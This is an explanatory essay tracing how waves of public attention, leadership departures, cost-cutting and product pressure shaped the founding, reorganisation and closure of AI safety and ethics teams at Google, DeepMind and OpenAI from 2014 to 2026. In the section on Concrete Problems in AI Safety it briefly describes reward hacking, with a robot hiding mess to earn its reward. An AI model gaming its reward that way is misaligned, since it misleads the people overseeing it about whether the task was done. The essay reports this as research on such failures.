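# How public attention shaped the founding and closing of corporate AI safety teams

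## What these teams are and how public attention might affect them

AI safety teams are groups within technology companies that mainly study or reduce harm from the company's own AI. That harm might come from a hiring tool that ranks women below men, or a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have founded these teams since 2014, under names such as "responsible AI", "alignment" and "preparedness". They have also renamed, merged, cut or closed many of them.

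Many of these changes happened close to an attention wave, a period of months in which news coverage and political activity about some kind of AI harm rise well above their earlier level and then fall. This timing has led to a common suspicion that companies start safety teams when public attention is high and close them once it fades. But there are other possible explanations, and testing whether attention caused the changes requires being clear about what the teams do and what counts as closing one.

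### The work and the powers

Alignment teams research how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded in 2023, is the best-known example. Much of this research concerns systems more capable than today's, so a company can postpone it without making any current product worse. Product safety teams, by contrast, write usage rules, build filters and catch people who abuse a service, and a company that stopped doing this would notice within days.

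Ethics teams deal mainly with fairness, discrimination, privacy and social effects. They examine training data, measure how a system treats different groups and advise the people building products. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Evaluation teams often supply the measurements for a company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Review boards are committees of senior staff or outsiders who judge particular projects. Their members usually have other jobs, and a board can cease to exist just because it stops meeting.

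A team's name is a poor guide to its strength. An evaluation team with release authority, the recognised power to delay or stop a launch, is much stronger than a team of equal size that only writes a memo. Computing power matters most to alignment and evaluation teams, because experiments on large models need the same chips that product groups want. The right to publish lets outsiders check a team's findings and gives researchers a reason to stay.

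Safety teams also differ in whom they report problems to and what else that person is responsible for. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that in July 2026 OpenAI put a single executive in charge of both research and safety. Google has moved teams both into and out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that responsible AI teams were moving there "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people was leaving DeepMind for the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. Staff feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. Google did not close the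 team, but a move like this may matter more than a change of name.

### What can happen to a team

A founding creates a named unit with its own staff. A renaming changes the unit's name and sometimes its brief. A merger puts two units under one head, as when OpenAI combined safety and research while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A cut reduces a unit's staff or money but keeps the unit. Dissolution ends the team as a named unit, whether its members resign, lose their jobs or move to other teams. It is usually called integration when the company moves them into research or product teams instead of keeping a separate unit.

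Headlines tend to use "disbanded" for all of these endings. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. The two sides hardly disagree about the arrangement, but they disagree about whether a team split up by subject is still a team. Senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, the work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

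The Next Web set out the case for integrating risk analysts into product teams. In that argument, a central risk unit can become a place where warnings are filed but not acted on, and analysts who sit beside the engineers are better placed to change what they build. But no single group now sees all of a model's risks together, and OpenAI has not named the people inside the product teams who would have to call for a halt. Whether integration's benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on whether somebody still has release authority, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

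Google similarly divided its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people after the team's founder left the role, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90 percent of the team moved to trust and safety, the division that fights abuse of Google's services, and the rest stayed where they were. Again, there were apparently no layoffs.

Political scientists met the same problem with government agencies. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) distinguished termination, in which a government abolishes a body without replacing it, from succession, in which one or more new bodies take over a similar task. By that standard, both Preparedness and Responsible Innovation look like successions. Peters and Hogwood conceded that reorganisation can amount to "moving boxes around" while the contents stay the same, but they thought that a moved unit changes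 over time because it receives different ideas and orders from above.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public concern comes and goes is that of the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, began from the environment. American interest in it had surged within a few years, much faster than the environment itself had changed, so the surge needed some other explanation. Downs proposed a cycle of five stages:

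1. In the pre-problem stage the bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public takes notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. People are frightened and at the same time confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. Next comes a spreading sense of what progress would cost. Cars cause much of the smog, for example, but millions of people value the mobility and go on buying cars.
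4. Intense interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote that institutions created at the height of concern "almost always persist", which suggests that safety teams would usually survive the fourth and fifth stages. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran most of the American "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972, after poverty had faded as a central issue. President Nixon tried to dismantle it in 1973, but federal courts ruled against him. President Reagan ended its successor agency in 1981, eliminating about 1,000 jobs, though most of the programmes carried on in other departments.

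A company safety team has no legislature-approved budget to protect it, and a chief executive can usually dissolve it with a memo. So the idea that fading public attention closes safety teams assumes that companies kept them largely for the attention, a premise Downs does not supply.

Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on government by comparing 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982 with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked a decade later, and in one, social welfare, a decade earlier. Foundings alone fit less well, peaking in the same decade as concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three. These results give modest support for attention as a cause, but they are measured in decades, and a wave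 of attention to AI may last a few months. Later writers have also found a circularity in this kind of reasoning, since news coverage, lobbying and new laws are symptoms of an issue's prominence as much as causes of it.

Closures are also harder to interpret because replacements make up a larger share of changes after a burst of foundings. In commerce policy, they rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. One reason, according to Peters and Hogwood, is that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and must then fix the design. If companies behave the same way, some teams founded in a hurry would disappear a year or two later even if public attention never faded.

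Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, namely those that mostly hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Algorithmic discrimination fits this description rather well, but catastrophic risk from advanced AI fits it badly because it would endanger nearly everyone and makes gripping news. If Downs is right, attention to the work of ethics teams should fade more reliably than attention to the work of alignment and evaluation teams.

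### Decoupling

Public attention may also keep a team in place but reduce it to a formality. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments because the law, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence lead outsiders to expect them. They argued that having these departments brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. Their examples include safety departments, as well as No Smoking signs, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence even if it doesn't enforce them.

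When the expected structure gets in the way of production, an organisation could drop the structure and lose legitimacy, or obey it and lose efficiency. Meyer and Rowan thought that most would instead practise decoupling, which means keeping the visible structure while daily work goes on unchanged. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and figures on actual performance are no longer visible. A decoupled safety team would have a web page, a set of principles and a respected head, but products would launch on the same dates as before.

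Decoupling is a milder charge than ethics washing, in which a company uses ethics bodies to improve its reputation or avoid regulation, because decoupling does not require anyone to deceive. Meyer and Rowan stressed that staff in such organisations mostly act in good faith and often make things work behind the scenes. Their article is theoretical, with examples from schools and hospitals and suggestions for further research, so it offers a hypothesis about AI companies but no evidence for it.

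If the hypothesis is right, counting team names is an unreliable way to track which teams survive. A count would record a decoupled team as surviving because it still has its name, even though it has lost its influence. It would record an integrated team as closed, even though the team may have lost only its name.

### Other reasons why teams start and end

Some founders believed AI was dangerous before the public gave it any thought, and may have set up safety work for that reason alone. Competition for researchers is a more practical motive. Specialists are scarce enough to choose their employer, and some want to work on safety. The Next Web noted that OpenAI hired the last head of Preparedness away from Anthropic in February 2026. Google had lost leading AI staff to both companies in the months before its reorganisation, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid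 Google leadership shake-up*.

Cost-cutting and product pressure are easy to confuse. A firm that cuts costs tries to spend less everywhere, so its safety team will probably shrink along with other units. OpenAI described the Preparedness change as streamlining. The change came ahead of a planned stock market listing, and the company had also closed its video app, Sora. Product pressure is pressure to release products quickly, and it can weaken a safety team even at a firm with plenty of money. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

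A team can lose its defender when its leader departs. This explanation fits Responsible Innovation, whose founder left the role before Google split the team. But Heidecke left OpenAI as part of a reorganisation, so the plan may have caused the departure. Changes in more senior leadership may also matter. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that change in early August 2026, weeks before news that the responsibility team would leave DeepMind.

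The explanation based on legal duties is the closest to Meyer and Rowan's argument. Once a law requires risk tests or incident reports, someone has to produce them, even after the news coverage that helped pass the law has faded.

Each explanation implies a different pattern in time.

| Explanation | Teams should start | Teams should end |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Soon after a peak, at several companies, on the harm in the news | As coverage of that harm fades, even at growing companies |
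| Founders' convictions | At or near the company's founding, before any wave | When founders leave or change their minds |
| Competition for researchers | When rivals build similar teams or recruit heavily | After key researchers leave |
| Cost-cutting | In years of growth, if it bears on foundings at all | During wider layoffs or savings drives, alongside other units |
| Product pressure | No clear prediction | Around a rival's launch or a rushed release, even at a peak of attention |
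| Departure of a leader | When a company hires a prominent figure | Within weeks or months of the departure |
| Legal duties | Between the passing of a law and its first deadlines | Rarely while the duty lasts |
| Repair of a hasty design | No clear prediction | A year or two after a burst of foundings, with a successor in place |

The rows overlap in practice. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 started both a surge of public attention and a product race, so the same months could favour a new alignment team and harm an old ethics team. Attention can also affect teams indirectly, through another row, by helping to pass a law or drawing researchers into the field. That effect would come long after the coverage had died down.

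Reported dates may also differ from the actual ones, because companies announce foundings when it suits them and news of a closure often comes from a leak. The reported end of Preparedness, for example, took more than two weeks to reach the press. Closing a safety team may also generate coverage, so a fair test has to look at the coverage before each closure.

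## 2014 to 2019: the first safety researchers and the first ethics boards

### The board promised with DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, meaning software that could learn any task a human mind can. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reported that a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase and declined to say more. Fortune (2019) later put the price at £400 million. The technology news site The Information reported the most unusual term of the sale, which was that DeepMind had insisted on a joint ethics board to write rules for what Google could do with the technology. *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search not robots* relayed that report the next day. Hal Hodson's 2019 investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, described a stronger arrangement, in which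 a signed agreement gave the board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed later in 2014 that he was setting up the board. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, he said people at Google needed "to be cognizant of" the risks, and added with a laugh, "We're still playing Atari games currently." Google never published the members' names, and in January 2017 the Guardian was still asking what had become of the board. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk mentions a safety council, apparently the same body, that met once, at Musk's company SpaceX. DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success.

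Public alarm can't explain why the board was founded, because the alarm came months after the sale. DeepMind's founders were worried much earlier. One of them, Shane Legg, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In a conversation that the newsletter Techzi dates to 2012, Hassabis persuaded Musk that dangerous AI could also threaten a colony on Mars, and Musk then invested in DeepMind. If anything, the board drew attention to the risk. Within days of the sale, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) asked what DeepMind was "so worried about" and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

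So the founders' convictions best explain why the board existed. But those convictions were apparently too weak to keep it meeting after the founders sold the company, and Google could easily ignore an occasional question from a journalist.

DeepMind's second attempt was DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit with its own staff that launched in October 2017 to study subjects such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. Its outside fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By then the company had already faced a scandal. Its health division had built Streams, a mobile app for hospital staff, using records covering 1.6 million people from the Royal Free hospital in London. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law in its handling of patients' data.

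This timing fits the public-attention explanation better than the 2014 board's does, though three months is a short time to plan a research unit and recruit its fellows. The press had been covering the data deal since spring 2016, so DeepMind could have started planning under pressure well before the ruling. The unit did not end criticism of the deal. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) recalled a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the unlawful data sharing.

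In November 2018 Google took over Streams. MIT Technology Review noted that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company. The co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had built the health team up to 100 people, went on leave in August 2019, and a spokeswoman did not say why. DeepMind later stopped using the Ethics & Society name but kept employing ethics researchers. Its technical safety team has lasted much longer.

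### The alarm of 2014 and 2015 and OpenAI's first safety researchers

The first wave of public attention to advanced AI began in spring 2014. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in the Independent that experts were not preparing seriously enough for machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argues that a machine far more capable than humans would pursue whatever goal it had, that people could easily give it the wrong one, and that they might then be unable to stop it. Musk recommended the book in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

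In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter was milder than the headlines about it. Its signatories included Hawking, Musk, leading AI researchers and DeepMind's three founders. Musk also gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. By comparison, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations working on the problem, at about $1 million each.

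OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its first well-known safety researchers were Dario Amodei, who came from Google in mid-2016 and led the safety work, and Paul Christiano, who came from Berkeley in early 2017. Both had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané, who between them worked at Google, Stanford and OpenAI.

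The paper turned a philosophical worry into a list of experiments. It is about accidents, cases in which a designer had one thing in mind and the system did something else and caused harm. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
- **Reward hacking:** if its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot covers the mess up.
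- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback which stray objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that much of the public discussion had been about extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents, and that researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without invoking such scenarios. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial answer to the oversight problem. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, a program learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. It learned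 to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI went on to train ChatGPT with a version of this method.

The timing suggests that the attention wave could have caused these hires, since OpenAI opened within a year of the open letter. But the researchers joined at least about a year and a half after the letter, when no customer, regulator or newspaper was asking a laboratory with no products to employ them. Christiano had co-written a technical paper with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, before the wave. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a private email to Musk that May, he gave a competitive reason for a new laboratory, saying it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

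Conviction again looks like the main cause, but it is hard to separate from public attention because *Superintelligence* increased both. The book gave journalists a story and persuaded some of the people who would go on to fund and run laboratories. The attention probably mattered most by bringing in money and making the subject respectable enough for machine-learning researchers to work on, and both effects outlasted the news coverage.

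### The wave of 2018

The next wave of public attention was about harm that was already happening, and it affected companies with products and large workforces. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The scandal was about privacy more than AI, but it led to Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before Congress in April and left people much less willing to trust technology companies to police themselves. In early May Facebook announced that it had formed a team to look for bias in its AI software. The announcement came within weeks of the peak in attention and addressed the harm in the news, which is close to what the public-attention explanation predicts, although the work behind it may have started earlier.

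The wave's best evidence about AI itself came from studies of face recognition. In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 percent. All three companies had released new versions within seven months. Publicity evidently led product engineers to improve their programs, whether or not their company had an ethics team.

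At Google the pressure came from staff. In September 2017 the company signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The contract became public in March 2018, and thousands of employees signed a petition against it, partly because the analysis could make drone strikes more accurate. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles.

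### Google's AI Principles and the team that applied them

The principles listed seven aims, including social benefit, safety and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Most accounts treat the document as Google's response to Maven. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* gives the usual order of events, with the petition first, then the decision to withdraw, then the principles. But Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* credits Gennai with co-writing the principles with other experts in 2017, before the protest, and with setting up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018.

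Both accounts can be true. A draft may well have existed in 2017, the year Google signed the Maven contract, and Google had an obvious interest in showing that it had thought about ethics before its staff forced it to. The protest is still the most likely reason the principles came out in June 2018 with a ban on weapons. Public attention seems to have determined the date and prominence, and perhaps the size, of a team that people inside Google already wanted.

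For more than five years, teams from across Google could submit projects to Responsible Innovation, where Gennai's staff checked them against the principles, gave advice and sometimes said no. The staff stopped the release of image generators and of voice synthesis that people could have used to make deepfakes, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In 2023 they carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of the chatbot Bard. A company report credits the team with a decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as human.

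Every Google project must pass a privacy review, but for most projects a review against the AI Principles was optional. This weakened the review team, which had authority mainly over the releases of people who had asked for its opinion. In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said this gave "more centralized governance", while some members feared that they would end up protecting the company more than its users. In 2023 the most advanced models were reviewed elsewhere, and a separate council at Google DeepMind handled the ethics review of Gemini, Google's main model.

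The split happened in January 2024, when Gennai left her post and most of the staff moved to trust and safety. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the principles, left the company the same month. A Google spokesman said the change would "strengthen and scale" the work by putting it at the centre of an established operation. He would not say how AI reviews would work afterwards, and some staff had not heard either.

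Fading attention does not explain this ending well. The Maven protest was long over by 2019, and Google left the team largely alone for years afterward. It broke the team up when AI was in the news almost every day, and within a year of signing a voluntary White House pledge to assess AI's risks. The other pressures were all present: Google was racing to catch up in generative AI, it had spent a year laying off thousands of people, and the team had lost its founder. These happened so close together that nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

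### ATEAC, 26 March to 4 April 2019

The Maven protest also contributed to a much shorter-lived body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which Google announced on 26 March 2019. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, traced Google's decision to set up the outside council partly to that backlash. Google said in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider hard questions under the AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

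The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician in South Africa
- De Kai, a specialist in machine translation in Hong Kong
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
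- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

People immediately objected to James over her statements about transgender people and her organisation's positions on immigration and climate change. Gibbens's work for the defence industry reopened the argument about Maven. On Saturday 30 March Acquisti announced that he would not serve, because he did not think the council was "the right forum" for work on fairness and rights.

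On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James. By 5:30 that afternoon 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employees who signed later reached 2,476. In a passage that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, the signatories wrote that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", which they called a misuse of the language of diversity. MIT Technology Review suggested that the appointments may have been meant to placate critics on the right. This is a guess based on timing, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met President Trump at about the time of the announcement.

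The remaining members now had to justify themselves in public. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reported that Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be. He called the invitation to James "a grave error", recommended that Google remove her, and decided to stay and argue with her. Bryson also stayed, saying she knew "worse about one of the other people" than about James. Piper (2019) pointed out in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* that by Wednesday 3 April one member had gone and petitions were calling for the removal of two more, who were two of the three women on the council.

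Google closed ATEAC on 4 April, nine days after the council was created and before it had ever met. Google said that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, gave the best account of what the council would have done. The members were to spend the whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition, and the Google staff she spoke to seemed deeply worried about the technology. She thought Google had deliberately picked outspoken people who disagreed with one another, because it wanted views it would never have in-house. She also said nobody had ever meant the council to have executive control.

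Critics saw that lack of power as the central fault. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) described membership as an unpaid, "toothless" position and doubted that anyone could understand all of Google's AI work in four meetings a year, let alone guide it. Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether frank advice is worth having when the company is free to ignore it.

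Public attention helped create ATEAC, and more attention led Google to close it within days, which contradicts the idea that companies close these bodies when attention fades. The council was easy to close because it had no staff, little or no budget, and no product that depended on it. Google's internal ethics work continued, including at Responsible Innovation and on the Ethical AI research team, whose leaders came into conflict with the company in 2020.

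### The charge of ethics washing

By the time ATEAC collapsed, its critics had a name for what they thought was happening: "ethics washing". Wagner credits the term to the legal scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in May 2018. Wagner argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology were accepting ethics as the easy option, making it the new "industry self-regulation". He warned that a company that promises to go beyond the law may use the promise as an opportunity to ignore the law. His leading example was DeepMind's response to the patient-data ruling.

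He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics scheme seriously. The scheme should involve everyone affected early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, have transparent procedures for explaining decisions, and set out a stable, justified list of standards. It should not replace fundamental rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Google's arrangements in spring 2019 met perhaps two of these conditions in part. The AI Principles were a list of standards, and ATEAC would have brought in a few outsiders for four meetings. Nobody outside the company could oversee its decisions, and Google did not commit to explaining them.

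Rodrigo Ochigame, writing in The Intercept in 2019, described the promotion of "ethical AI" as a strategic lobbying effort. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned face recognition that year, while Microsoft was lobbying for milder laws that would require technical adjustments such as tests for bias. Ochigame added that big firms might prefer mild rules to none, since they can afford specialist compliance teams and smaller rivals can't. If so, a law can protect a safety team partly because the law suits the company.

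The companies defended themselves by saying that they were acting before the law required it. Bryson paraphrased Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that technology firms are the battlefield and cannot just wait for governments. Microsoft could also point out that it had called for some regulation of AI, which suggests that avoiding regulation was not its only aim, though Ochigame's point about mild rules is a fair answer. Microsoft also had an internal ethics committee, Aether, as well as published principles.

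Some outsiders also gave companies credit. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that the initiatives were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but that their success was still unproven. Bryson suggested that companies had a more self-interested reason to be sincere, because they worry about liability and want to be able to show that they took care. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Maven, replied in effect that a body with no authority to restrain a company exists "for the press of it all".

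Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was on the rise but thought its critics were wrong when they had begun to treat ethics itself as a cover-up, because moral reasoning is one of the tools people need to judge a company's policies, including its ethics boards.

The charge is easier to test by looking at what a body changed than by judging the motives behind it. Responsible Innovation blocked products that Google could have released, so it was more than decoration, even if publicity helped to create it. The founders of DeepMind's 2014 board were sincere, but the board had no visible effect. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that operated for three years. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023) recounts that in June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting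 the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned.

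## 2020 to 2023: ethics teams in a public dispute and in the layoffs

### Google's Ethical AI team and the disputed paper

Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on software that describes images in words, started Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini, joined as co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI laboratory. It mainly did research, and it could change a product only by persuading the people who built it.

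The team sometimes succeeded in changing Google's products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, described how Gmail's suggested replies once defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member spoke quietly with an engineer on the project, and the feature eventually stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to public figures and sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. But product groups did not regularly lend the team engineers, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for safeguards herself.

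In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They called it *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, because such a model can repeat words, as a parrot does, without knowing what they mean. It reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the draft's four objections:

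- **Energy and money:** one estimate put the emissions from an elaborate method of training a single model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars produce in their lifetimes. An ordinary training run of BERT, Google's own language model, came to less than one tonne.
- **Unexamined data:** the training text is too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist language, and it over-represents the countries that write most of the internet.
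- **Misdirected research:** money goes into larger models instead of models that might understand language or learn from smaller, well-chosen data.
- **False fluency:** people can use convincing text to deceive others, and may trust it when it is wrong. In 2017 police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

One academic who saw the submitted paper thought it "middle of the road". But the paper was about a technology that Google's main business increasingly depended on, because BERT helped run its search engine.

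### Two versions of Gebru's exit

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager read her criticisms from a document he was not allowed to send her, and she wrote a six-page reply. On 1 December she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team had time to prepare. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. The next evening Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment.

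Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's message to the list alongside an email to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that Gebru's group had shared the paper one day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. He said that she resigned after Google declined conditions she had set, while Gebru said that Google fired her. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing, had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, and in two months had heard nothing from public relations and policy except requests for updates.

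The two sides agree on most of the events. Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions and at a later date, but Google made her departure immediate. Kacholia justified this by saying that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. An employer doesn't need to object to someone's conduct to accept a resignation, so "fired" seems fairer than "resigned".

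Dean's criticism of the paper's scholarship is hard to accept as a reason for suppressing it. The draft had 128 references, and authors normally fix missing citations by adding them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Its published author list, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, includes "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell. Dean's complaint about short notice is stronger, although according to a Washington Post report reprinted by Prasashan, other employees said Google did not generally enforce its publishing guidelines on everyone else.

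It remains unclear who decided to block the paper and why. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Gebru had also spent two years arguing with managers about their treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Either the resistance to the research or her conflicts with managers could have made executives less patient with her.

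### What the publicity did for the team

Gebru announced her exit on Twitter on 2 December. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against it, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Tech Brew (2021) reported that searches for "large language models" went from zero to 100 in the week after her announcement. These are presumably index numbers, with 100 marking the busiest week, so they show how suddenly interest rose but not how many people searched. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Sundar Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

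News coverage in 2018 had been about drones and face recognition, but now it was about a safety team. The publicity did not save the job of the team's other leader, Mitchell. She had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported the company's explanation that she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its systems. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. A company could well dismiss someone for taking such files, but Google was judging an employee who had been collecting evidence against it, and outsiders could not examine the files.

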